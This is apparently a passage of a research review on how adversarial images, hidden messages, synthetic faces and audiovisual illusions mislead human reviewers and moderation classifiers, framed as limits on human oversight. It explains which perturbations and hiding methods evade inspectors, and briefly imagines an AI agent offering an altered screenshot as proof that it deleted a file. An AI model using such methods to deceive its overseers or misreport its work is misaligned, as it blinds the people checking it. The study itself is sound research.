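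The effect did not depend on the starting photographs. Participants named the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same animals but came from outside the original collection, 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when they were random noise. For some categories, though, the pictures made from noise were unconvincing.

People remained harder to fool than the networks. The researchers typically needed about twice the perturbation to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust network that had not been used to design the images.

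In follow-up tests, showing people the untargeted pictures for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference. Elsayed and colleagues had left open whether people who look for longer are fundamentally more robust, or are still vulnerable, but only to perturbations that ordinary surrogate models cannot find. The follow-up favours the second explanation, at least for exposures of less than a second, but it did not test the minute that a careful reviewer might spend on a picture.

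The targeted result can also be used to estimate roughly how much a second reviewer would help. If two people judged the same picture independently, and each answered as the participants did, both would name the intended wrong animal at least 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and more often if some pictures are more convincing than others. In many of the remaining cases they would disagree, which could alert them to a problem. Gaziv and colleagues collected answers from at least two people for every picture they analysed, but they do not determine which of these weaknesses everyone shares and which are peculiar to one person.

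Robust networks can also make pictures easier to recognize. *L-WISE* (2024) used one to help novices learn unfamiliar visual categories. It started learners on pictures that the network rated as easy, and used the network to enhance the pictures so that their correct category was more obvious. On the final test, learners' accuracy above chance was 33 to 72% higher than a control group's. Some of this gain may have come from the selection of pictures rather than their enhancement, but the result still supports the idea that the features robust networks respond to are useful to people.

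### How large is a budget of 30?

If a perturbation of L2 size 30 changes all 150,528 colour values of a picture equally, the change per value, on the experiment's scale of 0 to 1, is:

30 / √150,528 = 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 20 brightness levels. A perturbation that altered only a quarter of the values could change each by about 39 levels.

The table compares this budget with those of the earlier experiments, with all L2 sizes calculated for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The L∞ budgets are upper limits, so the true L2 sizes may be smaller.

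| Perturbation | Change per colour value (levels of 255) | L2 size | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, ε = 2 | up to 2 | up to 3 | Chose the targeted one of two pictures 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| Ordinary networks, ε = 16 | up to 16 | up to 24 | Few errors in naming single pictures |
| Random change | about 20 | 30 | Recognition unimpaired |
| Ordinary network, L2 budget of 30 | about 20 | 30 | Almost none on the category named |
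| Robust network, L2 budget of 30 | about 20 | 30 | Named the target 60% of the time (chance 11%) |
| Ordinary networks, ε = 32, brief exposure | up to 32 | up to 49 | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |

The tasks differ, so the effects are only roughly comparable, but size clearly does not explain why the robust network's perturbations have such a strong effect. At 20 levels per value, they are smaller than the budget of 32 in the 2018 experiment, which found a much weaker effect. They are about ten times the smallest budget used by Veerabadran and colleagues and slightly larger than the largest.

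The perturbation is small in the sense that it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, but it is still visible. A change of 20 levels is 8% of the full brightness range, and people see enough of a difference to report a crab where there was a dog.

Random noise of the same size is harmless because it is spread over so many directions. A picture with 150,528 values can change in 150,528 independent directions, and random noise of size 30 typically moves it only about 0.077 along any one of them. An optimized perturbation of the same size can move it the full 30 in a single direction, 388 times as far. We therefore learn very little from tests with random noise about how a reviewer will cope with an optimized image.

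### Steering neurons in the visual brain

If robust networks have found directions that matter to biological vision, images designed with these networks should also change activity in the brain. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, using electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. This area is the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects.

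On the first day, the monkeys saw more than 10,000 photographs while electrodes recorded from about ten sites, most of which picked up several neurons. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses. They then used the model to perturb new photographs to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and perturbed photographs.

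Activity shifted in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. A site's normal range, from its weakest to its strongest response, spans about four. On single pictures, the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effects, rising to 4.9 times when the researchers averaged over pictures. One site that normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second reached an average of 514. The researchers also produced a recognizable version of the MIT logo as a pattern of activity while showing the monkeys sequences of pictures that imitated natural eye movements.

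The network overestimated how strong and precise the effects would be. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so the researchers computed a new one for each picture. Altering live video in this way would require computing a new perturbation for every frame.

The researchers found the perturbations nearly imperceptible but did not test whether the changes affected what the monkeys saw. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same percept. The recordings also covered only about ten sites in an area with about 10 million neurons. The monkey experiments therefore show that a picture can push some neurons far outside their usual range, but not whether this causes recognition errors.

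Because this study used only a robust network, it cannot show that robust networks are better than ordinary ones at steering neurons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types directly. The researchers fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to recordings from face-selective areas in two macaques, and the two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then selected the five most reliable recording sites. For each site, they used both networks separately to turn ten photographs into series of eleven pictures that should raise or lower the site's response in even steps.

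In the first monkey, the measured responses correlated with the intended steps at 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one, and in the second monkey at 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's pictures tended to emphasize the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasized textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' measured responses.

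Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the wider project, which covers five macaques and ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and a self-attention network steered neurons consistently, which suggests that the advantage comes from the training rather than the network's design. Wang and colleagues add that some networks that fail to steer neurons can still predict which of the other networks' pictures will succeed. Their simple model attributes this to errors in the weights on fine detail, which do little harm when a network is used to evaluate pictures that vary mainly in coarse structure but dominate when it is used to design them.

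So far, the evidence for the human brain comes from computational models. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) built models of brain-imaging responses from four people and attacked the models. Models that used different ordinary networks predicted the brain data equally well, but their most sensitive directions had almost nothing in common.

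The two researchers then let each perturbation grow until it had a fixed effect on its own model. Robust networks needed larger perturbations to reach this effect, but these transferred well to other models, especially other robust ones. They also changed the pictures in ways that made visual sense. Perturbations aimed at a brain area that responds to faces made pictures more or less face-like, and those aimed at an area for scenes turned people into parts of the background. Random noise of equal size had much less effect, which suggests that size alone does not explain why the perturbations transferred. McNeal and Ratan Murty present the altered pictures as predictions for future experiments, and nobody in the study viewed them in a brain scanner.

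### Why strong transfer does not mean shared category boundaries

Other measurements are less favourable to robust networks as models of vision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with neural recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two and used it to score how car-like or chair-like each picture was. They did the same for each network and calculated how well the scores matched, picture by picture, within each category.

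The two monkeys' scores correlated with each other at about 0.57 after a correction for noise. The scores of 43 ordinary networks correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average, and the networks most accurate on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys least. Adversarial training made networks much more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys.

This does not contradict the steering experiments, because the two methods measure different things. Qian and colleagues tested whether a network and a brain rank many unaltered pictures in the same order, while the steering experiments tested whether a network can be used to find the direction in which to change one particular picture. Prince and colleagues found a large difference in steering between two networks that predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well.

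Reznik and colleagues generated pictures to make robust networks disagree, and on these pictures each network predicted people's choices no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence that robust networks and people have different category boundaries.

The difficulty of the pictures does not explain the failure. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched only 48.0 to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of other people matched about 93%. The networks were also near chance on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same category.

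Because the search had been for pictures that these particular networks misclassified, Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used in it. On average, a network agreed with a participant on 67.3% of the pictures, two participants agreed with each other on 81.3%, and two networks agreed on 67.2%. Among these 17 networks, the researchers found no sign that the more robust ones matched people better.

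Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that fits this pattern. When an ordinary and a robust network disagreed about an optimized picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. When the researchers optimized pictures to make two robust networks disagree, people often could not recognize anything in them. The 2026 study avoided that problem by using an image generator, which gave all the pictures object-like forms.

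A network that reliably shifts people's answers could still predict them poorly because it switches its own answer at a smaller perturbation than people do. For example, a photograph of a dog might gradually change toward a cat as the perturbation grows, with the network switching its answer at an L2 distance of 10 and people switching at 20, in line with the twofold difference that Gaziv and colleagues found. At a distance of 30, both answer "cat", and transfer looks perfect. Between 10 and 20, they disagree about every picture. An experiment that always tests at 30 will therefore find agreement, while a search for disagreements will return only pictures between the two boundaries.

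Adversarial training also does little to determine how networks classify pictures that are far from any photograph. The networks in the 2026 study had learned to keep their answers stable when each colour value changed by up to 4 levels. That training doesn't determine where the boundary between a lion and a race car should lie among the strange shapes that an image generator can produce, but people categorize many of these shapes consistently.

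The two studies also used different robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L∞ perturbations shifted people's answers significantly less than those trained against L2 perturbations. The 2026 study used only L∞-trained networks, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other definitions of robustness. L2-trained networks might match people somewhat better, but nobody has yet tested them on pictures of this kind.

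This difference matters for human oversight. An attacker needs only some pictures that mislead people and can discard the rest. A company using a robust network to warn reviewers about misleading pictures would need it to predict human answers across all the pictures they might see. Current robust networks are good enough to help the attacker but too inaccurate for reliable warnings.

### Robustness to ordinary distortions

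People used to be much better than networks at recognizing objects in blurred, noisy or partly hidden pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage has largely gone. Large networks now learn from huge collections of web pictures that already contain blur and noise, so the researchers invented six distortions that rarely occur online, each with five strengths. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes.

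In a darkened laboratory, 19 people classified distorted pictures into 16 categories in a total of 11,400 trials. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and earned a bonus for good performance. The researchers compared the participants with 58 vision networks and also tested two general AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The best networks matched or beat the best person on most tests. They were far ahead when stickers or shapes covered part of the object, and when the brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern. People still beat every network on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and current models are probably better.

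However, networks that equal people in accuracy do not make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree (both right or both wrong) on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.38, and it would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures. Between people and networks, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers note that older networks had produced the same range, so the gain in accuracy had not made networks more human-like.

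These distortions are not adversarial examples, because nobody optimized them against a particular viewer. Performing well on them therefore doesn't show that a viewer can resist an attack.

### Were viewers fooled, or did the picture change?

Describing the answers in the 2023 experiment as errors assumes that a perturbed photograph of a dog is still a picture of a dog. That is easy to accept when the perturbation is faint and people recognize the dog as soon as they have time to look, but harder to defend when most people see the same other animal and more time makes little difference. One could equally say that the software has turned the picture into one of a cat, with smaller changes than anyone thought necessary.

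The same problem affects tests of networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied why robustness on CIFAR-10 improves so slowly, using attacks that change each value by up to 8 levels. Their best network classified 74% of the attacked pictures correctly. They predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, based on how it grew with network size and the amount of training data. They then showed people some of the pictures that had fooled the network and estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures would also be about 90%.

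This was because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer fitted its original label. One was labelled "horse", but people saw something else, so a network that saw exactly as people do would be marked wrong on it. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures "invalid" data, but also present some as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception". Their human test was small, so the 90% is only a rough estimate.

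How answers change with viewing time is better evidence of which description is right than the size of the perturbation. Size cannot settle the question, because neither norm tracks what people notice. The effect of the 2018 images mostly disappeared when people had unlimited time, so it makes sense to say the brief exposure had fooled them. If people still reported a cat in the 2023 images after a long, careful look, it would be more natural to say the picture had changed. The longest exposure in the 2023 experiment was 800 milliseconds, which is too short to tell.

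The question has a clear answer when the reviewer's task is to judge a fact outside the image. Suppose someone alters a lung scan so that a tumour looks like healthy tissue. The patient still has a tumour, so a radiologist who declares the lung healthy is wrong, whether they misread the scan or correctly read a scan that no longer matches the patient. The same applies to a photograph of a cracked weld, or to a screenshot that an AI agent presents as proof that it deleted a file.

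The reviewer is wrong in both cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the evidence is still visible in the image, more time, magnification or a second reader may reveal it. If the alteration has removed the evidence, every reader, however careful, will make the same mistake. Correcting it then requires information from elsewhere, such as the original file, a new scan or a check of the disk.

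When a rater chooses the more attractive of two pictures, or the one that looks more like a cat, the rater's impression is the only standard. A search that produces pictures people find more cat-like has therefore done what the rater asked for, even if it started from a photograph of a dog.

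## Illusions and image alterations that inspectors miss

People reviewing images can be misled by illusions or overlook visible details. In one case, a simulated robot hand appeared to its human raters to be grasping a ball that it was not touching. Many viewers can also miss a shadow that falls the wrong way or slight changes to thousands of pixels in a photograph. Looking more carefully may help a reviewer find a missed detail, but many illusions persist even after the viewer knows the truth.

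### How a single viewpoint misleads

A photograph records the direction that light came from but not how far it travelled. An object of width s at distance d fills an angle of roughly s/d, so a 10 cm ball at 1 metre and a 20 cm ball at 2 metres look the same size. Any picture therefore fits countless scenes, and the visual system has to settle on one.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, draws on a theory that treats seeing as statistical inference, in which the brain combines the image with expectations learned from experience:

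P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

If two scenes produce the same image, P(image | scene) is the same for both. The choice between them then depends only on P(scene), how common each scene is in the viewer's experience.

The hollow-face effect shows how strong these expectations can be. From the front, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face, because viewers have seen many faces that bulge outwards and almost none that curve inwards. Shading does not reveal the difference, since a hollow face lit from below resembles a normal face lit from above. The assumption that faces bulge outwards is right for every real face, so a viewer who abandoned it would make more mistakes elsewhere. The illusion works because someone has built a rare scene that produces the same image as a common one.

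A second viewpoint can show whether a ball is 1 metre or 2 metres away. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, a ball at 1 metre shifts by almost 6 degrees and a ball at 2 metres by about 3. A reviewer with a single fixed camera never gets this information, however long they look.

### Pictures that change with viewing distance

A hybrid image combines the fine detail of one picture with another's coarse pattern of light and dark. Viewers see the first picture up close and the second from across the room, where the fine detail is too small for the eye to resolve.

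An image 20 cm wide fills about 23 degrees of the visual field from half a metre away. If it contains 100 pairs of light and dark stripes, the viewer sees about 4 pairs per degree, close to the spacing that people see best. From 5 metres there are about 44 pairs per degree, near the limit of human vision. A pattern of only 5 broad pairs becomes easier to see over the same distance, as it goes from about 0.2 to 2 pairs per degree. If an image combines one picture made of fine detail with another made of broad patterns, a reviewer who always sits at a desk may therefore see only the first.

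Image generators can now produce similar pictures in bulk. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid hateful words and symbols in harmless scenes such as forests and deserts. They used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated picture's layout follow a second image. Three members of the research team inspected all 1,860 results. When they saw no message, they looked again at blurred and shrunken versions, which lose fine detail much as a distant picture does.

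By majority vote, 1,571 images contained a complete message, and the annotators had missed 540 of these, about a third, when they first looked. They had missed 59% of the hidden words but only 19% of the hidden symbols. The annotators knew that each image might contain a message and had a list of the possibilities, so moderators who expect an ordinary landscape would probably miss more.

Automated moderators did worse. The best of six moderation classifiers caught 21% of the images with hidden words and 25% of those with hidden symbols, and the best of nine general models that accept both images and text caught about 10%. Some of the classifiers hardly recognized these messages even when they weren't hidden, so their low scores are weak evidence of the effect of hiding. But the best classifier caught 70% of the unhidden words and 85% of the unhidden symbols, so hiding the message cut its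 success rate by about 70%. Blurring the images and then raising their contrast improved automated detection considerably. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Images between two categories

In the duck–rabbit, a drawing that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow published in 1899, people can see either animal. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used Stable Diffusion to produce a graded series of such pictures. The generator turns a text prompt into a list of numbers, e, and the researchers mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

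e(α) = (1 − α) · e(duck) + α · e(rabbit)

They made 300 images with α between 0.3 and 0.7 and asked people to call each one a duck or a rabbit. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

P("rabbit" | α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

Here α₀ is the mixture at which the answers split evenly, and β describes how sharply they change from one animal to the other. The researchers fitted the same curve to the outputs of eight image classifiers.

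People switched closer to the midpoint of 0.5 than the classifiers did, and the classifiers leaned further toward "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more sharply than people. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave broadly similar results, though the classifiers' biases were smaller. A brain-inspired network was not substantially more human-like than the others.

Switching closer to 0.5 does not make people more accurate, because the midpoint comes from the generator's representation of text and a half-and-half picture has no correct label. A difference in switching points still matters when a person and a classifier are supposed to enforce the same rule. If people switched at 0.5 and a classifier at 0.4, they would disagree about most pictures in between. Someone who wanted to get a picture past one of them could aim for that range.

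### Lighting, shadows and upside-down faces

People are poor at judging whether the light in a picture makes physical sense. Fukiage cites experiments from 2004 to 2019 in which observers missed substantial inconsistencies in lighting, shadows and reflections. The 2026 study measured how unnatural such errors look by having participants rate pictures on a five-point scale. Participants had no time limit and were told beforehand which kind of alteration to look for.

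The pictures included 96 computer-generated scenes for each of three alterations. In one set, two objects swapped shadows, and in another they swapped reflections. In the third, the central object was a mirror image of the original, so its shading contradicted that of its neighbours. Participants readily noticed a wrong shadow under a teapot, whose spout shows which way the shadow should point, but tolerated one under a rounded model of a cow. They also objected strongly to reflections of a slightly wrong colour.

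In the Thatcher illusion, flipping the eyes and mouth of an upright face makes it look grotesque, but the change is hard to see when the whole picture is upside down. Participants also rated 140 faces, and the flipped features lowered the ratings 2.5 times as much in upright faces as in upside-down ones.

The results for lighting direction come from less than a third of the raters. Fukiage excluded participants whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's, which removed about a fifth of the raters for shadows and reflections but 36 of the 52 for lighting direction. The remaining 16 rated the altered pictures a full point less natural than the originals, while the excluded 36 rated the two almost the same (a difference of 0.05 points).

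Screening made sense for Fukiage's purpose of comparing reliable human ratings with AI models. But the excluded raters matter more for human oversight, because a company cannot assume that its reviewers resemble the 16 who passed. Carelessness probably explains some of the exclusions, but it should have affected the shadow and reflection tests about equally, so the difference in exclusions between the two tests probably came mostly from people who could not see the error or found the instructions confusing.

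Image generators are insensitive to some of the same errors. Fukiage measured how much harder it was for 25 image and video generators to predict an altered picture than the original. This difference correlated with the human ratings at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting, although the typical generator's correlation for lighting was only 0.33. A generator's pictures may therefore contain errors that viewers overlook, and a tool that uses its predictions to detect fakes could miss them too. The generators differed from people on wrongly coloured reflections, which bothered people but made pictures only slightly harder to predict.

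### Telling synthetic images from photographs

In the latest meta-analysis of synthetic faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, slightly above chance. If viewers either recognize a picture's origin or guess, they recognized about 12 in 100 pictures. In experiments that tried to improve detection, average accuracy was 62.2%. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts how well a particular reviewer will do with images from a particular generator.

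An earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers, *As good as chance*, concluded that people perform at chance on synthetic media generally. The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because the earlier estimates were very uncertain and the authors counted any result they could not distinguish from 50% as chance. For synthetic voices, the estimate was 62%, with an interval from 38% to 83%.

Stockner and colleagues also found that people judge real faces more accurately than synthetic ones. A tendency to answer "real" would produce this pattern, but some synthetic faces look more real to people than photographs do. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants judged 62% of real photographs and 80% of new faces made with ChatGPT to be real. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* discusses one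 explanation, that synthetic faces look more average and therefore more familiar.

Talent for recognizing faces helps only a little. PsyPost reports an experiment in which ordinary participants were right 50.7% of the time and "super-recognizers", people with exceptional memory for faces, were right 57.3% of the time. Other subjects can be harder than faces. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes.

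In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps people tell synthetic faces from real ones. Each of the 524 participants saw real photographs mixed with faces from one of five generators. Half the test showed single pictures, and half showed a real and a synthetic face side by side. Between two rounds of testing, some participants watched a five-minute video about flaws common to all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The others received a shorter lesson on the generator they were tested on. The table gives the share of correct answers for single pictures, with 46 to 60 people in each group.

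| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Specific lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Images from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the polished, idealized look of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, which untrained viewers notice more easily than odd skin texture or mismatched earrings. Viewers scored high on these pictures, whereas most viewers in the other experiment accepted the ChatGPT faces as real. The two experiments used different prompts and photographs, so accuracy evidently depends on more than the generator.

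The general lesson backfired for Stable Diffusion 3.5 because participants became more suspicious of real photographs. The specific lesson did not have this effect, but it requires knowing which generator to expect, and a reviewer who receives a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which generator might have made it. The gains lasted, with no significant drop in accuracy in any group when 342 participants returned five months later.

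The experiment had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which telling people about visible flaws made almost no difference. Such advice also goes out of date when developers fix the flaws.

### Images altered to fool AI models

Besides generating a synthetic face, an attacker can alter a genuine photograph just enough to mislead an AI model. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used surrogate networks to design perturbations that make commercial models describe a different picture. At a perturbation budget of ε = 16, the attack succeeded on 60% of images with GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

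The researchers then showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered photographs in random order and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean.

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | 42% | 98% |
| ε = 8 | 27.4% | 93.1% |

At the smaller budget, participants also flagged 6.9% of the clean photographs, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. If they flagged images at that rate even when they saw no perturbation, they noticed only about 22% of the altered images at ε = 8, compared with about 41% at ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues describe the study as small, so these figures are rough.

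In a second test, ten people saw 40 images altered by four attacks, all at ε = 16. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 84% of the images from one older attack but only 32% of those from the new one.

An attacker can deliberately make an alteration harder to see. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) confined the alteration to a square covering 14% of the picture but set no limit on how much the pixels inside it could change. Their software searches for a heavily textured area that matters to the network's decision, because people are less likely to notice changes in grass than the same changes in a clear sky. It varies the brightness of the pixels while preserving their basic colour, and it penalizes changes in smooth areas more heavily.

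In one study, 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed 20 pairs of pictures, each with the clean original beside the altered version. They correctly identified the altered picture in 4.2% of the pairs with the study's new patch, compared with 94.5% for a conventional patch.

The 4.2% figure is so low partly because participants could answer that both pictures looked clean. A forced-choice task might have picked up fainter impressions. People seldom felt confident enough to name the altered picture, but they may still have been somewhat sensitive to the change. An inspector who flags only what looks wrong would still usually miss the alteration.

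### When a person checks an AI reviewer's inputs

Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to assess photographs of damaged cars and asks an employee to check the photographs for tampering. One photograph in 1,000 has been perturbed, and the employee performs as well as the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Among 10,000 photographs, the employee would catch about 4 of the 10 altered ones at ε = 16 and wrongly flag about 200 others. At ε = 8, they would catch about 3 and wrongly flag nearly 700. A real employee would probably do worse, because half of the pictures in the experiment were altered and the participants were looking only for alterations.

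The employee would do better at comparing the photograph with the model's description of it. These perturbations change what the model reports, but a person still sees the damaged car. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people made few errors in naming single pictures at ε = 16. If the model describes an undamaged car, the employee can catch the mistake without noticing that the photograph was altered.

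This check requires the model to describe the image, since "approved" alone gives the employee nothing to compare. It would be less reliable against an attack meant only to change the model's estimate of a dent's size. It fails if the dent is synthetic, because the employee and the model will both identify damage that never happened.

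## Sounds and speech that people mishear

Some reviewers judge sound, for example when they check the transcript of an emergency call or decide whether a caller is really the customer. What people see can affect what they hear, and in one experiment mismatched lip movements more than doubled the share of sentences that people misheard. Listeners also usually accept a cloned voice as that of the person it imitates. Small optimized changes to the sound alone can make a machine transcribe words that nobody said, but there is no good evidence yet that such changes mislead people.

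### How lips, pitch and context change what people hear

In 1976 the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba-ba" onto a video of someone mouthing "ga-ga". According to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, about 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children reported hearing "da-da", which was in neither the sound nor the video. The illusion, now known as the McGurk effect, persisted even when people knew the sound and video didn't match.

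Larger tests have found a weaker and more variable effect. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers*, showed nine such clips to 307 people. The illusion occurred on 48% of trials in China and 44% in the United States. Some participants never experienced it, and others experienced it every time. The strongest clip produced it on 83% of trials and the weakest on 14%. Two people chosen at random who each saw the strongest clip once would both mishear it about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), compared with about 2% for the weakest clip.

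Magnotti and colleagues describe a model in which the brain relies more on whichever sense is more reliable. Write σ²(sound) and σ²(lips) for the variance, or noisiness, of the two sources. In the standard version of the model, the weight given to the lips is:

σ²(sound) / (σ²(sound) + σ²(lips))

If the sound and the video are equally noisy, the video gets a weight of 1/2. If background noise doubles the variance of the sound, the video's weight rises to 2/3. Experiments confirm that adding noise to the sound makes the illusion more common, so a misleading video should influence a reviewer most when the audio is poor.

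The balance of high and low frequencies can also determine which word people hear. In a recording that spread online in 2018, about half of listeners heard "Laurel" and the rest heard "Yanny" or something similar. The demonstration page *Laurel or Yanny?* explains that the frequencies above 1,000 hertz resemble "Yanny" and those below, "Laurel". Gwilliams and Wallisch (2020) trace the ambiguity to formants, frequency bands that the mouth and throat amplify and that distinguish vowels. When the low frequencies are strong, listeners can separate the two lowest formants, which are close together, and tend to hear "Laurel". When the low frequencies are weak, listeners mistake the two for a single formant and interpret the higher bands differently.

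The sound before a word can also change which word people hear. In an experiment with more than 500 people, Bosker (2018) switched some listeners from "Yanny" to "Laurel" by changing the preceding sound (*Putting Laurel and Yanny in context*). He attributes this to contrast, in which high frequencies seem weaker after a sound that is rich in them. *The impact of prior knowledge on perceiving vocal elements in MIDI-converted music* found that prior exposure affects the illusion of singing that people can experience when they hear instrumental versions of songs. Pressnitzer, Graves and colleagues (2018) point out in *Auditory Perception* that people often do not notice that a sound is ambiguous. A reviewer may therefore have no reason to play it again.

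### How much ordinary speech can lip movements change?

To find out whether illusions like these are rare, Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, tried to measure the fraction of natural speech that an illusion can make people misunderstand.

The researchers started with single syllables, pairing recordings of a speaker with video of the same speaker mouthing other sounds. Based on reports from ten people, they identified ten consonants that mismatched video could make people mishear. For example, a "b" sound paired with the lip movements of "w" could sound like "v", "f" or "p". Vowels were hard to change.

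They then sampled 200 common words from old novels, of which 147 contained a vulnerable consonant. For each of these, they dubbed the original sound onto a video of the speaker saying the word with different consonants. Twenty new participants watched the videos for half the words and heard only the sound for the other half.

To predict which words would work, the researchers described each word by 30 yes-or-no features, one for each vulnerable consonant at the start, middle or end of the word. They fitted these with ridge regression, a linear model that discourages large weights. Leaving out a constant term, it solves:

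minimize over w the sum of (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ lists the features of word i, yᵢ is how far the video reduced accuracy on that word, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. For words not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed drops in accuracy was 0.57. Words with a predicted drop above 30 percentage points had an average actual drop of 50 points, while those with a predicted drop below 10 points averaged 4.

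For the main experiment, Guan and Valiant randomly sampled 300 sentences of four to eight words from the novel *Little Women* and chose 32 that they expected to be vulnerable. They made two videos of each sentence, one with the original lip movements and one with altered lip movements, both with the original sound. The 1,306 online participants each watched six sentences once, three of them altered, wrote down what the speaker said, and rated their uncertainty from 0 to 100%. The researchers discarded the answers of 112 people who had not followed the instructions.

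| Measure | Comparison | Altered lip movements |
|---|---|---|
| Words misheard | 10.0% (sound only) | 24.8% |
| Words heard correctly but unclearly | 2.1% (sound only) | 5.1% |
| Sentences misheard | 13.4% (original video) | 32.8% |
| Average uncertainty about sentences heard correctly | 19.4% (original video) | 42.9% |

The 32.8% error rate does not apply to speech in general, because the researchers tested only sentences they thought would work. Density is the number of successes as a share of the whole sample. The altered video raised the error rate by more than 10 points for 23 sentences, or about 8% of the 300 sampled. Guan and Valiant give 11.5%, but that figure assumes a sample of 200, which conflicts with their description of the experiment. They regard their estimate as a lower bound, since they did not try the other sentences and better dubbing might work on more. But a sentence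 counts as a success even if the altered video misleads only a small minority of viewers, and all the recordings came from one speaker.

Predicting whole sentences was also harder than predicting words. The researchers scored each sentence by its most vulnerable word, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with the results. Adding information about how common the words were did not help.

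Many of the mistakes were nonsense that a reviewer would probably question, such as "up course bat saddle it" for "Of course that settled it." Others made sense, such as "I'll tell you Sunday" for "I'll tell you some day" and "Of course I can" for "Of course I am!" The experiment counted any wrong answer as a success, like an untargeted attack, so it does not show that someone could make listeners hear a particular false sentence. Listeners' lower confidence could offer some protection if it led them to ask for a repeat. But the published confidence figures cover only people who heard the sentence correctly, and those who misheard it may have felt more certain.

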